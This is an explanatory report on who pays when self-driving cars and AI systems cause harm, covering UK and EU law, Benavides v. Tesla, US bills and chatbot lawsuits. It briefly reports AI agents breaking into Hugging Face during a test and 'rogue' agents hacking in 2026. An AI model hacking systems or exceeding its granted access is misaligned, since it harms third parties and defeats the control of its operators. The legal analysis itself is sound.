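The UK Parliament also protected the "user-in-charge", the person who could take control but is letting the car drive itself. If the car speeds, this person commits no offense. They can still be guilty of offenses unrelated to how the car drives, such as being drunk or leaving it parked illegally. They also lose the protection if the car asks them to take over and they do not do so within the allotted time, or if they tamper with the car to use the system where it is not authorized. The immunity covers criminal offenses and penalty charges, but not lawsuits for damages.

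Almost none of this had been tried by late 2026. The government cannot authorize any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that the statement would follow in 2027 and would require cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The law firm CMS expects the Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027.

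Permits for driverless passenger services have been available since May 15, 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Uber and the software company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London that September, but under the ordinary rules for private hire cars. A licensed driver sits at the wheel and is legally responsible for the whole trip, even while the software drives. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. The insurer's strict liability probably does not cover these trips, because the 2018 Act treats a car as driving itself only if nobody needs to monitor it.

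The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that the government grants the permits, but the local transport authority, Transport for London, must also consent. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would hold on London's more complex roads.

### Carmakers that promised to pay

A carmaker can also accept responsibility without a statute. Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability when its cars drove autonomously. In 2022, Mercedes said it would take responsibility for crashes that its Drive Pilot system caused while engaged. At its launch in Germany, Drive Pilot let drivers look away from the road in slow motorway traffic, at up to 60 kilometers per hour.

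Such a promise can encourage investment for the same reason as Microsoft's promise to cover its customers' copyright suits. The promises were narrow, though. A driver who ignored Drive Pilot's request to take over could still be liable, and Mercedes made no similar promise for systems that drivers had to supervise. A pedestrian may also be unable to enforce a company's public statement. In Germany, the car's owner is strictly liable and compulsory insurance pays the victim, so the promise mainly affected who would ultimately pay. Nor was the promise the reason for the speed limit or the checks that the driver could take over, because international vehicle rules already required both.

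### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. McGee bent down to look for his phone. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

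Angulo and Benavides's family argued that Tesla should have done more to prevent this kind of mistake. Before trial in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*, the court reviewed their expert's opinions on where drivers could use Autopilot, how it monitored them, when it warned them or braked, and what Tesla had told them. The law firm WSHB reports that the plaintiffs also argued for punitive damages because Tesla's marketing suggested that the system could do more than it safely could.

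Tesla (2025) maintained that it had given extensive warnings, that the car was not defective, and that McGee alone caused the crash. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, according to Hoodline (2026), so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

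The punitive award raised what Tesla owed from a third of the loss to almost twice the loss. Whether that is too much depends partly on how many similar crashes cost Tesla nothing.

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek (2026). The amount it might have to pay after the verdict varied widely, even though its 33% share of the fault did not change.

| Outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
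|---|---|---|---|
| The jury's award | $43 million | $200 million | $243 million |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | $43 million | $129 million | $172 million |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | $43 million | $43 million | $86 million |
| No punitive damages | $43 million | $0 | $43 million |

Tesla argued that Florida law imposes the limit in the second row and that the Constitution imposes the one in the third. The second-row limit depends on counting only Tesla's share of the losses. If the limit were three times the full $129 million, the jury's award would be well within it.

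In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports the jury verdict" (Gairola, 2026, *Elon Musk's Tesla Must Pay $243 Milllion In 2019 Fatal Autopilot Crash*). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

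NetChoice says that it and other business groups also object that the jury judged a 2019 car by today's industry standards. If so, the jury made the hindsight error seen in the drawbridge experiment. But in 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, federal investigators had recommended that Tesla and other carmakers restrict where such systems work and monitor drivers better. The jury therefore did not need hindsight to identify these precautions, although it might still have exaggerated how obviously necessary they were.

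Tesla had some reason to expect a better result. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court barred punitive damages over another fatal 2019 Tesla crash because the driver's widow had not shown that the company likely knew its system would cause death or serious injury (Capriel, 2025, *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). The evidence in the two cases differed, but a carmaker planning its safety budget could hardly have predicted both outcomes.

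### What the companies changed

Tesla made its clearest change to driver monitoring before the verdict, in December 2023, when it recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger alerts and limits to Autopilot. The recall followed a federal investigation that lasted more than two years. In February 2026, California's motor vehicle agency, which had threatened to suspend Tesla's license to sell cars, announced that the company had stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state.

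Regulators are the most direct explanation for both changes. The prospect of damages may also have contributed, since the Benavides suit began in 2021, and so may the bad publicity from crashes. Nobody can separate these effects in one company's history. This resembles Graham's findings on older car defects, where regulators and reputation mattered most and liability sometimes brought improvements sooner.

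The verdict's effect on Tesla's legal strategy is clearer. In September 2026, Ifeng reported that Tesla had settled a lawsuit over a Model S that hit a fire truck while on Autopilot and had been settling pending cases faster since losing in Miami. The settlement's terms are secret, and settlements can compensate victims without making cars safer.

A Florida senator proposed limiting the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, but the bill failed in committee in March 2026. It would have moved the state toward assigning fault in advance, though by specifying who would not pay, as the gun makers' immunity does.

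Britain has set marketing rules before any similar verdict. From January 7, 2027, companies may not use terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless" to market a car to British users unless the government has listed or authorized it as able to drive itself. "Autopilot" is not on the list, but a separate offense covers any business communication likely to mislead users into thinking a car can drive itself. Simmons & Simmons advises companies to review their model names and brochures before the rules take effect. That review is easier than predicting what a jury will think of the advertising years later.

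Britain's rules on responsibility would have settled much less of the Benavides case. Autopilot required McGee to pay attention, so he would not have been a user-in-charge, and the special insurance rule would not have applied. A court would still have had to decide how far Tesla should have anticipated a distracted driver. Assigning fault in advance is clearest when the car does all the driving, but many cars on the road share the driving with a person.

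### Models of mixed traffic

In *Automatorts*, Talley (2019) models traffic that mixes self-driving cars and human drivers. A human can brake at the last moment, while a self-driving car's behavior depends on choices its designers made earlier. Talley therefore argues that courts should judge the design, as in product liability, rather than whether the software drove carefully at the moment of the crash.

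Other people's care still matters, since a pedestrian who recognizes a self-driving car may step into the road and expect it to stop. Talley finds that negligence and strict liability with a defense for the other party's carelessness both work here, as they do in the basic model of care. But the right standard of care for people might be higher or lower around self-driving cars than around human drivers.

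*Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) adds the maker's decision to do research and the driver's decision to switch to a self-driving car. The following figures are invented yearly averages per car. They show how liability can affect research even if everyone takes the right care.

| Car | Cost of care | Remaining expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven | $300 | $500 | $800 |
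| Self-driving, before research | $150 | $450 | $600 |
| Self-driving, after research | $100 | $250 | $350 |

If everyone is strictly liable, a driver who switches to a self-driving car saves $800 in effort and expected damages, and so will pay up to $800 more for the car. The maker earns $200 per car before the research and $450 after. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing for accidents, so switching saves only the $300 of effort. The maker also owes nothing if it takes due care, so it earns $150 per car before the research and $200 after. Research that costs $100 per car is worthwhile for society, but the maker does it only under strict liability.

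The same figures illustrate a danger that Talley identifies, which arises if the maker is strictly liable but human drivers are liable only for negligence. Drivers will then still pay only $300 for a self-driving car. Even after the research, care and damages cost the maker $350, so it cannot sell the car at a profit. People keep driving themselves, which costs society more than twice as much. A strict rule for self-driving cars alone could therefore delay a safer technology, unless buyers valued the free time enough to make up the difference.

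Users who owe nothing for crashes also have no reason to limit how much they travel. De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues would make the user pay the state after an accident, while the maker pays damages to the victim. The user's payment would depend on how good the car's technology was.

In a 2020 model by Shavell, self-driving cars can injure each other's users, and payments go to the state instead of the injured party. Suppose two cars collide and each user loses $10,000. If each pays the other $10,000, the payments cancel out and each bears only $10,000 of the $20,000 total loss. If both pay the state instead, each bears the full $20,000 and has the right incentive to limit travel. Injured people would then need their own insurance.

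### Why cars are easier than AI agents

A crash happens at a known time and place, and the victim usually knows which car was involved. Even so, Tesla complained after its trial that the judge should not have admitted some of the evidence about data. The flower wholesaler, by contrast, might never find out which company's agent canceled its reservations.

Driving is also a narrower task than those a general-purpose AI agent may take on. In *When Engineering Meets Economics*, Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser distinguish between tasks whose correct performance engineers can specify in advance and those whose results they can easily measure. Stopping at a red light is easy to specify. Merging into traffic is harder to specify, but an observer can see whether it ended safely. An agent with access to email, payments and other companies' software can pursue a goal in ways nobody specified, and some of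 the harm may stay hidden. Regulators can approve a car for certain roads and compare it with a careful driver, but they have no similar set of approved conditions or standard of comparison for everything a general-purpose agent might do.

Finally, British law already required motorists to insure against injuring others, so Parliament could place the new liability on insurers, who had long records of ordinary crashes. Most AI users have no equivalent insurance. Copying the 2018 Act would also not cover the wholesaler's lost sales while a computer system is down, because the insurer is liable for death, injury and property damage, but not for lost sales of that kind.

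## How do AI laws and lawsuits divide responsibility now?

Britain wrote special statutes for self-driving cars, but few legislatures have done the same for AI agents that make purchases or write code. In early December 2026, EU rules specifying which companies are liable for defective software were about to take effect. California had removed one defense but otherwise left its courts to decide fault. Congress was considering some bills to widen liability and others to remove it. Courts had begun to decide AI cases under much older law.

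### Europe's list of who pays

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. The date was originally December 9, but *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it.

The directive specifies in advance several kinds of companies that can be liable. If a software firm sells an agent that runs on a lab's model, and a flaw in the model makes the agent defective, both companies are liable and the victim can collect the whole loss from either. A company that puts its own brand on an agent counts as the manufacturer even if another company built it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its European importer or representative is liable too, which gives European importers a reason to ask American labs about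 their testing. A liable company cannot reduce the victim's award by blaming a careless third party, though the victim's own carelessness can reduce it.

A court still has to judge the product afterward. The victim must prove that it was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. The directive makes this easier by requiring the court to presume a defect, unless the company proves otherwise, if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The presumption about evidence penalizes a lab for hiding its test results, but not for failing to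 run the tests.

A company also remains liable for a missing safety update as long as it controls the software, so a lab that runs its model on its own servers must keep looking for flaws after the model goes on sale. The company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. What the lab itself knew doesn't matter, so it gains nothing by ignoring published research. But the defense also gives it little reason to discover dangers that nobody else has found.

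The directive would not compensate the flower wholesaler for three days of lost sales. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that isn't purely for business, and loss of private data.

Each EU country must also pass its own law to carry out the directive. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on December 4 that Austria's government had not sent its bill to parliament. A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so Austrian victims may have to rely on the old law for a while.

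### The directive that Europe withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, on AI liability, for cases in which the victim claims that someone was careless. Courts would still have judged fault after the harm, but the directive would have made these claims easier to prove. It would have given victims access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

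Members of the European Parliament argued over the withdrawal in October 2026. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens wanted new liability rules, while the center-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act, the EU's main safety regulation for AI, was enough. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but the fines do not compensate people who were harmed.

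The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability law to cover testing and development as well. That would fill a gap, because a manufacturer is not liable under the new product rules if it never put the product on the market or into service. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, says several members of Parliament see gaps in the protection of people and businesses when such experiments go wrong.

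### California removes an excuse

California's AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more to blame.

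If the wholesaler sued in California, the lab could not argue that the agent acted on its own. It could still argue that nobody would expect an order for roses to lead to a break-in, and that the hotel ignored a warning. California's law therefore stops all three firms from blaming the software, but it does not help a jury divide the fault among them. The law probably has little effect on safety spending unless courts would otherwise have accepted that defense.

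### Bills in Congress

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would create a federal right to sue AI developers. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about its system, and strictly liable for a defective system that was unreasonably dangerous.

The bill generally makes the deployer liable only as a backup to the developer. It defines deployers to include anyone who uses an AI system in their own business, such as the hotel. A court would normally dismiss the deployer from a suit if the developer was in court and able to pay, unless the deployer had substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could owe everything the developer would have owed, and could then try to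 recover the money from the developer.

This reverses residual-manufacturer liability, under which the maker pays what its customer cannot. It would give the hotel a reason to buy from companies that can pay for the harm they cause, and those companies have more to lose from an unsafe model. But it could also make a small business pay for harm from a design it could not inspect or change. The law professor Anat Lior, who spoke to Axios, supports a similar order of responsibility, in which the leading labs, which she thinks are often best placed to do so, bear most of the liability, and hosts and deployers share it when their choices contribute to the harm.

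A narrower proposal followed the hacking incidents of summer 2026. On September 30, Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push at the hearing to make the makers and users of advanced models liable, so that they would do more to prevent such attacks. Hawley's planned bill would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Graham (2026) reported the next day, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill covering civil and criminal liability for hacking.

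Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. A lab is negligent if it skips a $10,000 safeguard that would have prevented $50,000 of expected harm. But it may not be reckless if it never tested the model and so never learned of the danger. Victims could still sue for negligence if the bill only added to state law, but if it replaced state law, labs could have less reason to test than they do now.

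Other proposals raise the same concern about state law. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would also override state AI laws. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and parts of it would override state AI laws too. Anthropic said that the bill's wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it. Overriding a state's rules on safety reports would hardly affect liability, but overriding its negligence law would remove the main basis for suing a developer. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp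 Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat proposed draft legislation in October that would make such suits easier.

The RISE Act, which Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would instead limit developers' liability. If a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional used an AI system to serve a client, nobody could sue the developer over the system's errors unless the developer had been reckless or had deliberately done wrong. In return, the developer would have to publish the model's test results and the main instructions that shape its behavior, and explain the model's known limits to the professionals.

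In De Chiara and colleagues' model, making users liable encourages checking, but the developer doesn't invest in accuracy because users can't see it. The RISE Act could partly solve that problem by requiring developers to publish their test results, but it wouldn't require them to reach any particular level of safety. Doctors could then choose a more accurate system, but the patient, who bears the injury, usually has no say in the choice.

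| Law or bill | Method | Status in early December 2026 | Could the wholesaler recover its lost sales? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Names the companies that pay, but a court judges the defect | Covers products marketed after December 8, 2026 | No |
| EU AI liability directive | Court judges fault, with easier proof | Withdrawn | Not applicable |
| California's AB 316 | Court judges fault | In force | Only if existing law allows it |
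| AI LEAD Act | Names the developer, with the deployer as backup; a court judges care or the defect | Proposed | Possibly: financial harm counts, but the bill does not clearly let companies sue |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Court judges recklessness | Proposed | Possibly, if a firm was reckless |
| RISE Act | Removes the developer's liability on set conditions | Proposed | Unaffected, because no professional was serving a client |

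The day before the hearing, AI executives signed a commitment at the White House to develop their technology safely. President Trump called it "morally binding". It gives victims no new right to sue, but a plaintiff might use it as evidence of what the companies considered reasonable care.

### What courts have ruled

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterward. Another page of the airline's website said he could not. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, an argument similar to the one AB 316 now bars in California. The tribunal rejected it and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to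 make its chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. The deployer therefore bore the whole loss, even though the user could have found the right answer by following a link. No chatbot supplier was a party to the case, so the tribunal did not consider whether one should share the cost. Its decisions do not bind other courts.

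A Munich court rejected a similar argument in a ruling on Google's AI summaries. The summaries had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams, according to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026). Google argued that users were responsible for checking the results themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). But users' checks would not have reliably protected the publisher, which had no control over who read the summary or whether they believed it.

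In LG München I (2026), decided on May 28, the court held that the summaries were Google's own content, so the company could not use the protections that EU law gives to search engines and to companies that host other people's material. The court granted an interim injunction, which orders Google to stop publishing the false statements but does not award damages. Google said in June that it intended to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026). Because Google both develops the model and runs the search engine, the case does not show how a German court would divide fault between a developer and a separate deployer.

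In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 following long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. The judge treated the app as a product, at least where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had helped build its technology into the app. A supplier of AI technology could therefore face a claim over another company's chatbot. But the judge decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim, and did not find anyone at fault.

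Criminal hacking law also requires a responsible person. Techdirt reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said in an August 2026 ruling that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal law against hacking. Working out which person is difficult. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate hearing that the need to prove intent could limit such laws, because legislators wrote them for human perpetrators.

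### Settled and unfinished cases

The parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case reached a jury. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement included Character.AI, its two founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. Without them, other companies cannot learn how the defendants divided the payment, which a developer or deployer would most want to know when setting its safety budget.

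*Raine v. OpenAI* is pending. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. In its reply, OpenAI partly blamed Adam Raine, arguing that he had misused ChatGPT in ways its terms prohibited. AB 316 does not prevent this argument, because it allows evidence of another person's fault. A jury may have to decide how much responsibility a 16-year-old in distress can bear for getting around a safeguard.

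The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) deals with a petition to coordinate *Raine* with other suits over ChatGPT. There were about two dozen suits by July 2026, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the judge approved the lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Microsoft is also a defendant. The litigation could take years, so developers may have to plan several generations of models before they learn what these courts consider careful.

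Some AI lawsuits involve victims who never used the product. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself. The judge let the case continue alongside related suits in state court but did not decide who was at fault. Such cases raise the question, long asked about gun makers, of whether a company should pay when a customer harms someone else. One important difference is that an AI company may be able to see the customer's conversations and close the account.

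### Moving the loss by contract

Companies can divide losses among themselves by contract without waiting for these rulings, mainly through three kinds of terms. A disclaimer leaves the customer to bear its own losses. A liability cap limits what the vendor owes the customer. An indemnity requires one side to pay claims that outsiders bring against the other.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives an example of the first kind. JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses from its AI agent. The new EU directive won't change that, because it covers harm to people but not money an agent loses for them.

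A liability cap can considerably weaken a developer's incentive to invest in safety. Suppose the software firm has paid the wholesaler $100,000 and could normally reclaim half from the lab. If their contract caps the lab's liability at one year's fees, which were $12,000, the lab pays $12,000 instead of $50,000. With this customer, the lab has as little to lose as if it owned only $12,000. The software firm bears the remaining $88,000, so it has a strong reason to add its own safeguards, but it cannot retrain the lab's model.

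If the wholesaler sues the lab directly, the cap does not protect the lab, because the wholesaler never agreed to it and its claim does not come from the contract. If the software firm agreed to indemnify the lab, it must repay whatever the lab pays the wholesaler. But if the software firm cannot pay, for example because it is bankrupt, the lab bears the loss.

Legislatures can restrict these contract terms. The EU directive bars companies from using contracts to limit their liability to injured people, but mostly leaves them free to divide the cost among themselves afterward. For example, a manufacturer can agree not to reclaim money from a small or very small software supplier. Such an agreement protects start-ups from ruinous bills and weakens their incentive to find defects, although victims can still sue them. The AI LEAD Act would go further and void unreasonable limits on liability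 in contracts between developers and deployers.

### Rival proposals

Herbosch thinks existing law is mostly adequate for AI agents. The Air Canada case supports this view, because the tribunal made the airline pay without needing an AI statute. Ohm also praised the common law, which judges develop case by case, as flexible enough for new situations, but he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Existing law works least well for victims like the wholesaler, who may be unable to claim for lost sales even if the court is flexible about AI.

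Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, would give contracts a larger role. A hospital and a travel agency face different risks from the same model, and a contract can reflect that better than a general rule can. But contracts cannot protect third parties, whom Ball addresses in a separate framework for private governance. Under that framework, developers that meet the safety standards of government-approved private bodies would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. How well this protects third parties would depend on those standards, and bodies that compete for developers' business might be tempted to relax them.

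Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), suggest registering AI agents so that each has an identifiable person or company behind it. Like a license plate, registration would let the wholesaler find out whose agent had canceled its reservations, which it might otherwise never learn. This would strengthen either method of assigning responsibility, because a firm that expects to avoid being identified has little reason to take care under any rule. But registration does not settle whether the named person must pay for all the harm an agent causes or only for harm caused by carelessness, and someone who intends harm may run an unregistered agent.

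Haykel's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* compares liability with immunity for developers that take specified safety measures, and with funds that compensate victims without proof of fault. Like any detailed rule, immunity rewards only the precautions lawmakers list. A fund can pay victims quickly, including those who could never prove which company was careless, but a fund that charged every company a flat rate would reward care no more than the vaccine tax does.

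The EU directive allows a limited version of such a fund. If there is no liable company, or the company cannot pay, a member state may compensate the victim through a special scheme, preferably one not funded with public money.

### Have lawsuits changed what AI companies do?

The clearest change in safeguards came at Character.AI. The company announced new protections for minors when Garcia sued in October 2024, and in November 2025 it gave up part of its business by barring users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It attributed the ban to news reports and questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission had also opened an inquiry, and senators had just proposed banning such chatbots for minors. Lawsuits probably contributed, if only because they produced much of the news, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the other pressures. The ban reduced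 the company's activity level, but it is not evidence that the company spent more on making its chatbots safe.

On the day Raine's parents sued, OpenAI outlined improvements it hoped to make for users in crisis, including better blocking of harmful content and easier access to emergency services. It introduced parental controls about a month later. OpenAI had probably begun planning the improvements before the suit was filed, since it could hardly have planned them within hours. It may have been expecting lawsuits, responding to earlier reports of harm, or both.

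Raine's parents allege in their suit that OpenAI uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If so, the company built the stronger safeguard where its legal risk was better established. The difference could have other explanations, since cutting off someone who is talking about suicide could also do harm. A comparison based on OpenAI's budgets would be better evidence than one made by its opponents in court.

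A court can also require a safeguard directly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a further hearing. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order only prevented the company from restoring access before that hearing.

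After the Air Canada ruling, reporters could no longer find the chatbot on the airline's website. The 812-dollar award alone is unlikely to have been the reason, but the ruling attracted worldwide publicity.

Liability may also be making companies less open about risks. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) predicts that company lawyers will push executives to tone down their warnings about AI, because a plaintiff can use each warning to show that the company foresaw the harm. This is a prediction, as is the senators' claim that liability would make companies do more to prevent attacks. None of these examples includes figures for safety spending before and after a lawsuit, so they show at most that legal pressure can influence particular safeguards, not that it increases a company's total investment in safety.
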